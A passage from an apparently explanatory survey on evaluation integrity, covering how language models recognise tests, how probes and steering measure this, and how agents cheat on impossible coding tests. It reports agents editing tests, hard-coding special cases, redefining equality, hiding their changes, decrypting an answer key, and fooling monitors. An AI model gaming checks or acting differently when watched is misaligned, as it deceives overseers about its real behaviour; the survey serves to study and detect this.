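4. A transcript's score was the share of those questions to which the model answered "test".

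The 12 models had AUCs between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Step 3 chooses among 21,699 possible sets of questions using about 150 transcripts, so luck in that choice may have raised the AUCs. It probably didn't raise them much, since four models that Li and colleagues checked on held-out transcripts still scored about 0.82 to 0.91. The newest model tested from each company scored higher than that company's older ones, so the leading models of late 2026, which came out after this test, can probably recognise tests more reliably.

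An AUC of 0.89 still leaves many errors. If the scores for tests and real conversations follow bell curves of equal width, a model that mistook only 1% of real conversations for tests would recognise about 28% of tests. With an AUC of 0.95, it would recognise half. A model that changed its behaviour only when it was that confident would behave normally in many tests.

The result also depends on which model wrote the transcripts. Every judge rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the writing model explained 11% of the variation in scores. A comparison of two judges can therefore give a different result if the real conversations come from other models.

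The wording of the question also affects the results. On two benchmarks built from real work tasks, GPT-5.4's answer was "test" at most 5% of the time when the question was about the conversation's motive, and more than 89% of the time when it was about the conversation's origin. Both answers are defensible. Using one fixed set of questions for all models lowered some AUCs by up to 0.08.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested suggests the idea to it, so the result is closer to an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. This method also assumes that the model answers honestly, which Li and colleagues point out nobody has tested.

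### Reading recognition from activations

A linear probe avoids the question. It reads the model's internal representations, also called activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair indicated that the model was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction v. The score of a new prompt with activations a is

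a·v / |v|

If v is (3, 4), a prompt with activations (2, 1) scores 10/5 = 2 and one with activations (−1, 2) scores 5/5 = 1, so the first prompt is further towards the "real user" side.

Heidari and colleagues tried this on six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, using real chats and questions from an honesty benchmark. Each model had at least one layer with an AUC above 0.7, but that figure somewhat overstates performance because it comes from the best of many layers. The AUC fell below 0.5 at several layers of the Olmo models.

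A successful probe shows that the activations contain something that differs between the two groups of prompts. It doesn't show that the model uses this information, or that the information is about being tested. Like the feature screens described earlier, a probe can succeed by detecting any difference between the groups, including their layout.

### Separating a test from its format

Benchmark questions usually have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, while real users write loosely. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by building four groups of prompts, including real chats that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. She trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, and another on all four groups. Both read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B:

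| Prompts | Origin | Usual probe says "test" | Probe trained on all four says "test" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | Test | 0% | 100% |
| Real chats | Real use | 0% | 0% |
| Real chats rewritten as benchmark questions | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the benchmark layout. It still classified real chats as real use when they were rewritten in an academic style without that layout, so tone made no difference. Devbunova had also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and ordinary chats, so length doesn't explain the result.

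The second probe looks much better, but it may have learned to tell the sources apart, since each group has its own source and the probe trained on examples from all of them. It could have picked up the style of the dialogue benchmark or traces left by the rewriting model. Neither probe labelled any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two well-known safety benchmarks, as a test. A stricter check would leave whole sources out of training and test the probe on those.

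Models asked directly whether a prompt is a test are also misled by benchmark layout. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 37 open models the chat transcripts from Needham and colleagues' collection, and 24 did better than chance. The best reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On Devbunova's four groups, the best AUC was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.644 to 0.491, because both called almost every prompt in benchmark layout a test.

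Larger models may rely less on layout. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters to explain their verdicts. In models below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned layout or obviously artificial details. In the largest, the share was about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved recalling a known benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose.

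A stated reason may not be the real one, so Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the verdict in two of the models. The top 5% of tokens supplied about 70% of the signal in Phi-3 Mini and 45% in the larger Phi-3 Medium. That fits the explanation, but two models from one family are weak evidence for a trend with model size.

In an earlier study, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) used probes on 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that evaluation awareness rises predictably with size. Nayan and colleagues found a weaker effect when they asked models directly. AUC rose by about 0.07 with a tenfold increase in size, while instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, added 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Because of the format problem, the probe results alone can't show whether bigger models more clearly represent the test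 itself or only its layout.

A model that recognises a test only by its layout can undermine the validity of a score as much as one that understands it is being tested. Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests from a few accompanying signals, without any concept of a test. Layout is also fair evidence of a test, since few users send four-option questions. The distinction matters mostly for the remedy, because an evaluator can change a benchmark's layout far more easily than its purpose.

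### Whether the model says so

Reasoning models sometimes write that a prompt looks like a test. Researchers call this verbalised evaluation awareness, and usually count it by having another language model read the reasoning. The rate depends heavily on the prompts:

- *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.
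- Heidari and colleagues found at least weak signs of it in 0.2% to 6.1% of outputs on honesty questions.
- Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, found it in 12.6% to 51.8% of outputs, mostly on requests for harmful help.

Training raises the rate at which models voice awareness of being tested. Heidari and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and found a rate of 0.9% after pretraining, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning, 3.8% after preference training and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. Feng and colleagues also found a marked rise after reinforcement learning in closely related models. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported an increase from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Heidari and colleagues mention that an outside evaluator declined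 to give an assessment of a leading model because the model voiced awareness too often.

An output that doesn't mention a test is harder to interpret. Heidari and colleagues compared the probe's score for each prompt with how clearly the output mentioned a test, and found correlations below 0.19 in every model. They concluded that models' internal representations are only loosely connected to their outputs.

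These correlations understate how well the probe predicts which outputs mention a test, because so few do. If only 5% do, even a probe that ranked all of them above the rest would have a correlation of about 0.39. The highest observed correlation, 0.188 for Qwen3-32B, corresponds to an AUC of roughly 0.74. However, a random direction in the same model reached 0.134, or an AUC of about 0.67, so little of this predictive power is specific to evaluation awareness.

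Steering, which means pushing the activations along the probe's direction while the model writes, gives more direct evidence of a link. When Heidari and colleagues steered towards the "evaluator" side, the average rating for stated awareness rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale, depending on the model. Strong steering also made some models produce empty or garbled text.

### Whether behaviour changes

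Researchers can check their methods on models they have trained to behave differently in tests. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to use Python type hints more often in tests than in real use. Type hints are notes in code about the kind of data a function expects. Steering made the model behave in tests as it did in real use, even though the steering direction came from the model before this training.

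Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained two models to use type hints more often in tests, then resampled the reasoning to remove statements about being tested. In the main model, no detectable statement remained, but it still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests. In the smaller model, the remaining gap was 65 points. A reviewer who searched only the reasoning would have missed both gaps. These results show that a model can adapt to a test without mentioning the test in its reasoning, but because the researchers trained this behaviour in, they don't show how often it arises by itself.

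Nayan and colleagues looked for this behaviour in 35 ordinary models by giving them the same harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests and 13.2% of those where the prompt said that a grader would assess the response. Compliance fell further, to 12.2%, when the prompt said the situation was real. Both statements may make the request seem more serious, so the drop under grading isn't good evidence that the models were responding to tests in particular.

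Only 21 of the 140 comparisons between a model's plain and framed requests were statistically significant, but the framing may also have had an effect in the other 119. With about 113 judged responses per model and framing, a shift would need to be about ten points to be detected reliably, assuming that 15% of requests got a different verdict under a new framing. Under the same assumption, detecting a five-point shift would take about 470 requests.

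The results also depend on how behaviour is scored. In the same experiment, counting refusals by keyword revealed one significant effect, while using a language-model judge revealed 21. An evaluator who used only keywords would have concluded that framing hardly matters.

Nayan and colleagues compared their measures of detection, behaviour and control across models. Only one of the 15 correlations was significant, the one between detecting tests and resisting the framings (−0.79). Taken at face value, it means that models that were better at recognising tests also changed their behaviour more in response to the framings. The other 14 correlations suggest that the abilities are separate, but noisy measurements weaken correlations, so some of the 14 may reflect real links.

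One simple check on an existing evaluation is to compare a model's results on the questions that look most like tests with its results on those that look least like them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, did this in a study of how training on harmful advice changes a model. The model changed as much on the most test-like questions as on the others. Kaplan does not treat this as ruling out an effect of recognising the test, and the check has little power when every question looks like a test.

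### Does stated awareness inflate safety scores?

Two results from 2026 seem to conflict. In May, Aranguri and Bloom of Goodfire, working with the UK's AI Security Institute, published *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*. According to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, it found that newer open models voice awareness of being tested more often, and that this makes them look safer. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added sentences about being tested to open models' reasoning, or removed them. Jonnalagadda (2026) reports that they found this had a limited effect on behaviour.

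Recognising a test can inflate a model's safety score and still have a limited effect on its behaviour, so both claims can be right if the effect is small. Suppose 40% of a model's outputs mention a test, and mentioning it makes a refusal ten percentage points more likely. The overall refusal rate then rises by four points, which inflates the safety score but which a researcher could fairly call limited.

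Another possibility is that the same internal state produces both the statement and the refusal. In that case the two would occur together, but editing the statement would change little. Feng and colleagues tested this on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model:

1. They found 147 sentences in which the model's reasoning mentioned a test.
2. They ranked the model's neurons, the individual numbers inside its layers, by how differently they behaved during those sentences.
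3. They held the top-ranked neurons at their usual values from the rest of the reasoning, and measured how often the model mentioned tests and refused harmful requests.

With 1,000 neurons held fixed, mentions of tests fell significantly while refusals stayed close to their normal level. When more neurons were held fixed, mentions stayed near zero but refusals kept falling. The removal of mentions can't explain this further fall in refusals, because there were hardly any mentions left to remove.

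Feng and colleagues also measured refusals on just the requests for which the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Holding 30,000 neurons fixed lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Doing the same to random neurons lowered it to 54.5%.

They then repeated the intervention while preserving the part of the neurons' output that points in the model's "refusal direction", which earlier research had linked to refusing. This let them divide the fall in refusals into three parts:

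| Source of the fall | Share |
|---|---|
| Removing sentences about being tested | 4% to 10% |
| Weakening the neurons' direct push towards refusal | 48% to 57% |
| Unstated awareness and other internal changes | 39% to 47% |

The first share is an upper limit, and its margin of error includes zero. The share would probably be larger on a benchmark where more outputs mention a test.

This supports Knecht and colleagues on the narrow question of whether the sentences themselves matter. It also explains why steering away from awareness can make a model look less safe even when awareness is not the cause. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an Anthropic experiment in which researchers suppressed features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to fake or suspicious content. The model then voiced much less awareness and misbehaved more. If those features also contribute directly to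 refusing, as the neurons in QwQ-32B do, some of the extra misbehaviour would occur even if awareness played no part.

How much unstated awareness contributes is still unclear. The last row of the table also includes every other internal change that the intervention caused. Feng and colleagues used a probe to check whether awareness had fallen. Before the model began to reason, the probe's score dropped by 1.98 with the chosen neurons and by 1.07 with random ones, so more than half of the first drop may not be specific to the chosen neurons. The refusal experiments also cover only one model.

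Comparing responses to different prompts also can't show that a model recognises a test and acts on it. Jonnalagadda's *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* reports that six models refused 7.5 to 13 points more often on prompts labelled as tests than on prompts labelled as real use, but the two sets contain different requests. If the tests ask for harmful help more often, they will draw more refusals whether or not the model recognises them. A fair comparison keeps the request the same and changes only the signs of a test, as the intervention tests do.

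### When recognising a test makes behaviour worse

The studies above mostly test whether awareness makes a model more cautious. It can also make a model less cautious, depending on what the model thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* divides statements by Qwen3-32B into those that describe a test of its abilities, such as following instructions, and those that describe a test of its limits. The model complied 24 to 46 points more often when it thought the test was about its abilities.

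Averaging over both kinds of suspicion can hide large effects. Suppose a model normally complies with 50% of requests, but with 65% when it suspects a test of ability and 35% when it suspects a test of safety. If the two suspicions are equally common, the average is still 50%, and awareness appears to have no effect. This could be another reason some studies find little change.

Hypothetical requests show the same pattern. When Nayan and colleagues presented 2,587 tasks to a small DeepSeek model as hypothetical instead of real, outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, while signs of awareness in its reasoning rose from 1.7% to 3.9%. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that steering models towards test awareness made them carry out harmful hypothetical tasks more often. The direction of the effect varied by model on tasks based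 on real data. A model may have less reason to refuse if it concludes that nothing is at stake.

The kind of grader may matter as well. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* reports an early result in which Qwen3.6-27B became more willing to take violent actions when steered towards the idea that a script would check its answer, and less willing when steered towards a human grader. In August 2026, Qi and colleagues reported on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that a model they had trained in environments it could exploit misbehaved mainly where a grader was present. Tests with a visible grader would overstate how often such a model misbehaves in ordinary use, the reverse of the Volkswagen case.

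A model that recognises a test can also use that knowledge to find the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 did this on BrowseComp by decrypting the answer key, according to the OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents. The model had to know which key to look for, so a general suspicion of being tested would not have been enough. The measures of refusal would not have caught this, but a transcript of the model's actions could.

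Even a developer looking for such cases can miss some. Anthropic later improved its check and found three more unintended solutions in the results of a single-agent version of the system. It marked all three as wrong, which lowered that version's score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

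## Changing the target to see whether the solution follows it

Unlike the methods described so far, an intervention test doesn't rely on traces of a leak, such as a suspicious column, a familiar test item or an edited file. The tester changes the evaluation target but not the real task, then compares the solution's behaviour before and after. An honest solution's output stays the same because it depends only on the task, while a solution that encodes the target either changes its output to match the new target or scores lower.

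Suppose an optimizer might be able to reach an answer key, and a tester replaces 40 of its correct answers with wrong ones. The measure is

F = share of the 40 items on which the output matches the new answer after the change − the same share before the change

| Solution | Matches before | Matches after | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out each answer | 2 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 0 |
| Reads the key | 1 of 40 | 37 of 40 | 0.9 |

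The "before" run is needed because an honest solution will sometimes give the same wrong answer as the altered key. The real score has to come from an untouched copy of the key, because scoring against the altered key would penalize an honest solution for correct answers.

A model that memorised answers in training can't follow an answer key that changes afterwards, so the tester changes the questions instead and measures how much the score drops. If BestPetting had been scored on pets whose adoption nobody had yet recorded, its score would have fallen by more than half, while an honest entry's would have stayed about the same.

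### Shuffling the labels

For a predictive model, the tester can shuffle the labels to break their relationship with the features, then rerun the whole pipeline from the raw data. Without leakage, the AUC should be about 0.5. A higher score means that some step passed label information to the model.

The timing of the shuffle matters a great deal. bioLeak, the R package described earlier, computes a *permutation gap*, the observed score minus the average over many shuffles. In one example from Korkmaz, the AUC is 0.5417 and the shuffled average is 0.5012, a gap of about 0.04. The quick version tests whether the model predicts anything at all by keeping its predictions fixed and shuffling only the labels they are compared with. In simulations with real signal and no leak, this version raised an alarm in 84% of runs, and in every run with 1,000 rows. In the ovarian cancer study, both the careful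 analysis and the leaky one had a p-value of 0.002, the lowest possible with 500 shuffles.

bioLeak can also retrain the model on each set of shuffled labels. That corrects a slight excess of false alarms in the quick version, but it doesn't recompute a column that someone built from the labels beforehand. The old column no longer matches the shuffled labels, so the retrained model scores near 0.5 and the leak looks like real signal. To find such a leak, the tester has to shuffle the labels before any step that uses them.

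Korkmaz's runs without real signal had random labels from the start, so they show what a full rerun would find. The clean pipeline had an AUC of about 0.50. Adding the average label of each person or batch raised it to 0.72–0.73, and adding a noisy copy of the label raised it to 0.99. With 500 rows, the test flagged the averages by person in every run and the averages by batch in 98% of runs. The single-column scan missed all of these averages.

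Rerunning the full pipeline on shuffled labels can't expose a column that leaked the target before the pipeline received it. In a table of loans, the collections-agency column reflects real defaults, so shuffling the defaults removes the column's correlation with them and the pipeline passes the test. Korkmaz's later biomarker value went undetected for the same reason. Shuffling only tests how the pipeline uses labels, so someone still has to check when each inherited column was recorded.

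The shuffle also has to preserve the structure of the data. If each patient has three rows with the same label, the tester should shuffle labels by patient, because shuffling them by row would create patients with mixed labels, which the real data doesn't contain. Computing time can also be an obstacle. Korkmaz estimates that retraining for every shuffle would have lengthened the main simulation from about 75 minutes to over 100 hours.

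### Replacing the test set

The best-known comparison of old and new test sets is by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image-recognition benchmarks, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. If years of repeated scoring had caused the drop, the models with the best scores on the old images should have lost the most. But gains on the old sets went with even larger gains on the new ones, so the better models tended to lose less. Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

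Language models have given more reason to suspect the old test sets, as with Qwen2.5's recall of MATH-500. Programming benchmarks have had similar trouble. SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real bugs in public software. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* describes SWE-bench Verified, a version published in August 2024, as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

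New items block only the shortcuts that depended on the old ones. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) counts 12 unearned passes out of 49 for Claude Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-6 Astra had none out of 96, though its true rate could still be almost 4%.

The comparison needs more items than people tend to expect. To detect a difference between accuracies p₁ and p₂ on two independent sets, with 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate, each set needs about

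n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Accuracy on the old and new sets | Items needed in each |
|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | About 200 |
| 85% and 80% | About 900 |
| 82% and 80% | About 6,000 |

A year of the AIME mathematics competition has only 30 problems, so comparing scores from one year with the next would reliably detect a drop from 80% to about 47%, but not a much smaller drop.

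Testers need fewer items if they rewrite each old item instead of writing unrelated ones, because they can compare the two versions directly. If a model gets 7% of the items right only in the old version and 2% right only in the new one, the difference is again five points, but about 275 pairs are enough to detect it. However, a model that has memorized the original may still be able to use it to answer the rewritten version.

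### Planting wrong answers

A planted answer works best if no honest solution would ever produce it. A single match is then strong evidence of copying. If a solution copies the key on a share u of items, m planted answers catch at least one copy with probability

1 − (1 − u)^m

A solution that copies 10% of the answers takes 29 planted items to catch with 95% probability, and one that copies 1% takes 299.

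The same idea can detect labels recovered from scores. The scorer uses wrong labels for the planted items when it gives feedback, and leaves those items out of the final score. An agent that works out labels from changes in the score will get the wrong label for any planted item it tests. In Anthropic's April study, agents recovered the labels of only five items. If that test had 1,000 items and the scorer had planted 50 wrong labels at random, the chance that the five included at least one planted label would be about 23%. Because the agents chose the items they were least sure about, planting wrong labels on borderline cases would make detection more likely.

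The method fails if the optimizer gets the answers from a source the evaluator didn't change. For example, a decoy answer key in the sandbox can't catch a model that learned the real answers in training or found them on the web.

### Closing a route instead

Sometimes it is easier to keep the target and remove the suspected path to it. Cursor ran the same models on SWE-bench Multilingual in a standard setup and a stricter one, because standard scores can reflect access to known fixes as well as coding ability. Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting scored 91.2% in the standard setup and 82.0% in the strict one. The nine-point drop is a direct estimate of score inflation, as long as the strict setup didn't also remove something a programmer could legitimately use.

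*ProgramBench* (2026), which asks models to rebuild existing programs from scratch, measured cheating when agents had internet access. Nine language-model judges voted on each run, and the majority flagged cheating in 36% of runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% by Claude Opus 4.6 and 20% by Gemini 3 Flash. *ProgramBench* considered this detection unreliable and blocked internet access instead.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

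Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed the tests so that they contradict the task description. An agent that follows the description has to fail, so a pass is evidence of cheating even if nobody reads the code. They built the benchmark in four steps:

1. They started from the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, where each solution is a single short program.
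2. Claude Sonnet 4 altered the tests in two ways. A *one-off* change alters one expected result, so that a test for f(2) = 4 becomes f(2) = 5. A *conflicting* change keeps the original test and adds the contradictory one, so that no ordinary function can pass both.
3. For SWE-bench, they ran the original human fix and an empty fix against the new tests, and dropped the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They also dropped tasks whose original fix failed in their setup, which left 349 SWE-bench tasks in each version. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they could not make these checks there.
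4. They gave agents access to the tests and up to ten submissions. The instructions forbade changing the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed one.

Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, later ran newer Claude models on 348 of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. The table combines the published cheating rates on SWE-bench tasks from both papers:

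| Model | One-off tests | Conflicting tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 70% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | – |
| o3 | 39% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | – | 28% to 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 18% |

On the one-off LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, though the newer Claude models cheated less than Sonnet 3.7. The 2026 results continue that decline, but Liang and colleagues allowed longer runs, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable.

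The agents used four methods. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote special cases for particular tests, redefined what "equal" means, and stored hidden state so that the same input could give different results. *ImpossibleBench* describes a run in which GPT-5 submitted five honest solutions that failed, then wrote a class that compares equal to any text. In another run, a test expected two different results from the same call, so Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote code that counted the calls and returned a different result on the second.

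A few honest solutions might pass the altered test by accident. But when Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, so that the agent couldn't deliberately cheat on them, the pass rate fell almost to zero. This suggests that accidental passes are rare, at least on SWE-bench.

Changes to the setup had large effects:

- Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them, which helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. It didn't stop special cases or redefined operators.
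- Letting an agent end the task and ask for a human lowered GPT-5's rate on conflicting tests from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It did much less for Claude Opus 4.1.
- Allowing several submissions raised the average rate on conflicting tests from 33% to 38%.

Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy tasks. Thaman found more exploits on harder tasks, but those tasks could still be solved honestly. Extra effort can't lead to an honest pass on an impossible task, and an agent that struggles with the surrounding code may not manage to cheat either.

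Because the outcome shows whether a run cheated, the benchmark can also measure how many cheats a monitor misses. As monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of the cheating runs on LiveCodeBench. On SWE-bench, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. One run that fooled Opus 4 presented a violation of the task as "backward compatibility".

Impossible tasks can also arise by accident. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that a setup error made unsolvable. The model kept trying to cheat, and even wrote and ran code on an external internet service.

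### How instructions and memory change the rate

How often agents cheat on impossible tasks depends heavily on what they have been told. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicts the specification. They told agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. In half the runs, they included a note that a human auditor would review every file change. In a later experiment without the note, they added a sentence telling the agent to put the specification first, leave the bad test failing and report it.

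| Model | Cheated, no note | Cheated, auditor note | Cheated, specification first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The figures in the last column come from 40 runs per model, and the figures in the other columns come from 60. The last column suggests that much of the cheating came from an ambiguous instruction. An agent that changes its code to fit the bad test could argue that passing was the goal. This excuse is weaker when the agent hides what it did, and the final report clearly explained the conflict in only 30% of the 467 cheating runs. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of its 83 cheating runs.

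Clear instructions may not be enough on larger tasks. Stricter wording lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, but only from 66% to 54% on SWE-bench. A tester who wants a pass to count as cheating should state that the specification comes first, and still expect some models to cheat.

Notes from harmless work can also raise an agent's cheating rate. Liang and colleagues gave agents ten earlier jobs in which the program was correct and the test was out of date, so updating the test was the right fix. The agents wrote notes that often included a rule such as updating the test whenever it disagrees with the program. With those notes, Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks rose from 29% to 74%, while Fable 5's stayed at about 18%. A low rate measured in a fresh session may therefore not hold for an agent that keeps notes.

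Liang and colleagues also reversed the design by giving the agent a correct test and a broken safeguard that it could not edit. The honest response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 stopped the test from detecting the fault in 3% of runs without notes and 82% with them. Across the models, most of these edits changed only the test's expected result, so a check for deleted tests would have missed them.

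### Adding or removing signs of a test

To check whether a solution detects the test, the tester can keep the task the same and change only the signs of being tested. Driving Volkswagen's cars on ordinary roads was a test of this kind. For a language model, the signs might be the layout of a benchmark, a mention of a grader or a visible scoring script.

Ozer and Nti's auditor note changes one such sign and keeps everything else the same. The note seems to have affected how much GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 cheated, but these per-model comparisons were unplanned, and the planned test across five models was not statistically significant. With the note, DeepSeek and Qwen reasoned far more often about whether someone would notice the cheating, but they cheated about as much as before. Measuring only what these two models wrote about an observer would have wrongly suggested that the note changed their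 behaviour.

A response to the note also doesn't prove that the model thought the task was a test. The model may be responding to the prospect of review, just as people in ordinary jobs may work more carefully when an auditor is coming. To separate these explanations, a tester would need two cues that don't mention review, one indicating real use and the other indicating a test.

### When the result misleads

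A fresh test set may be harder than the old one, as it was for Recht and colleagues. The resulting drop in score then looks like a leak unless the tester also has other models' scores on both sets.

A leak can also survive a change of target. In Anthropic's April study, shortcuts in the mathematics and coding data passed tests on data from a different distribution. The replacement has to break the suspected link, which for Perlich's cancer data means using patients from a fifth site.

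Detecting a rarely used leak by comparing scores takes a large test. If a solution has the answers to 2% of items and would otherwise be right 80% of the time, its score rises by only 0.4 points. Detecting that difference reliably between two independent sets would take about 156,000 items in each. By contrast, 149 planted answers would give a 95% chance of catching at least one copy.

A changed test may look artificial, because tests rarely contradict their specifications so plainly, and recent models may have read about ImpossibleBench in training. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's 120 original runs, but it cheated in about 30% of runs on the unfinished benchmark that peralice described. The tasks differ in many ways, so this doesn't show that the model recognised the impossible ones, but the absence of cheating on those tasks is weak evidence about its behaviour elsewhere.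 Tests that are wrong by accident, such as those in EvilGenie's ambiguous problems, look more natural.

### Which methods work across all four forms

Changing the target is the only one of these methods that applies to leaked features, contamination, reward tampering and test recognition. But no single change covers all four, so the tester has to suspect a particular one before choosing what to change.

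| Method | Leaked features | Contamination | Reward tampering | Test recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening single columns | Works in part: Korkmaz's scan caught every near-copy of the label but no group averages | Fails: Qwen2.5 recalled MATH-500 from its weights | Fails: o3 took an answer from the scorer's memory | Fails: the hackathon entries' text patterns were in their code |
| Contamination detectors | Fails: Edge-IIoTset's leak was in the spelling of zeros | Works in part: the AUC of average log-probability fell from 0.75 to 0.61 after reinforcement learning | Fails: the answer o3 took did not exist until the scorer ran | Fails: Kimi K3 reacted to an auditor note on newly written tasks |
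| Reviewing code and transcripts | Works in part: a code-tracing tool found 40 of 59 leaks in notebooks | Fails: Qwen2.5 could complete MATH-500 problems without opening a file | Works in part: monitors caught 42% to 65% of Zhong and colleagues' SWE-bench cheats | Works in part: the hackathon rules were readable, but Montoya and colleagues' model adapted without mentioning a test |
| Questions and probes for evaluation awareness | Fails: Edge-IIoTset's leak gave even naive Bayes a perfect score | Fails: Devbunova's probes labelled no prompt from two well-known safety benchmarks as a test | Fails: all 12 of Li and colleagues' models could recognise tests, which leaves open whether they tamper | Works in part: AUCs reached 0.89, but a probe mistook 94.5% of reformatted real chats for tests |
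| Changing the target or the signs of a test | Works in part: random labels exposed early column selection, but shuffling misses columns recorded after the outcome | Works: Qwen2.5 fell from 53.6% to 2.0% on newer problems | Works: GPT-5 passed 76% of one-off tests that an honest solution should fail | Works in part: road driving exposed Volkswagen, but an auditor note can change behaviour for other reasons |

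## How further search finds leaks that the detector misses

No detector catches every leak, and the missed ones matter more as an optimizer tries more candidates. If the optimizer keeps high-scoring candidates that aren't flagged, the leaks that remain are the ones the detector misses, even if nobody meant to hide them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) argues that simply keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a scorer's mistakes. In one of its examples, a change to a prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to reward, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

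### The selection calculation

Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidates, of which 1% leak, and every leaking candidate outscores every honest one. A detector has a 95% chance of catching each leak, independently of the others. The search then picks the highest-scoring candidate without a flag. The detector misses five of the 100 leaks on average, and the chance that it misses at least one is

1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

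The highest-scoring candidate that passes the detector is therefore a leak 99.4% of the time, even though a randomly chosen one would almost certainly not be. If the detector raises no false alarms, about 9,905 candidates remain, and only one in 2,000 of them is a leak.

With L leaking candidates and a miss rate of m, the chance is 1 − (1 − m)^L:

| Share of leaks caught | 1 leak | 10 leaks | 100 leaks | 1,000 leaks |
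|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Making a search ten times longer roughly cancels out a tenfold cut in the detector's miss rate. If a search produces 100 leaks, the detector can miss no more than about one leak in 2,000 to keep the chance of missing any of them below 5%. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) uses the term "overfitting tax" for this effect, in which the evaluator becomes more likely to overrate the top candidate as the search ranks more candidates.

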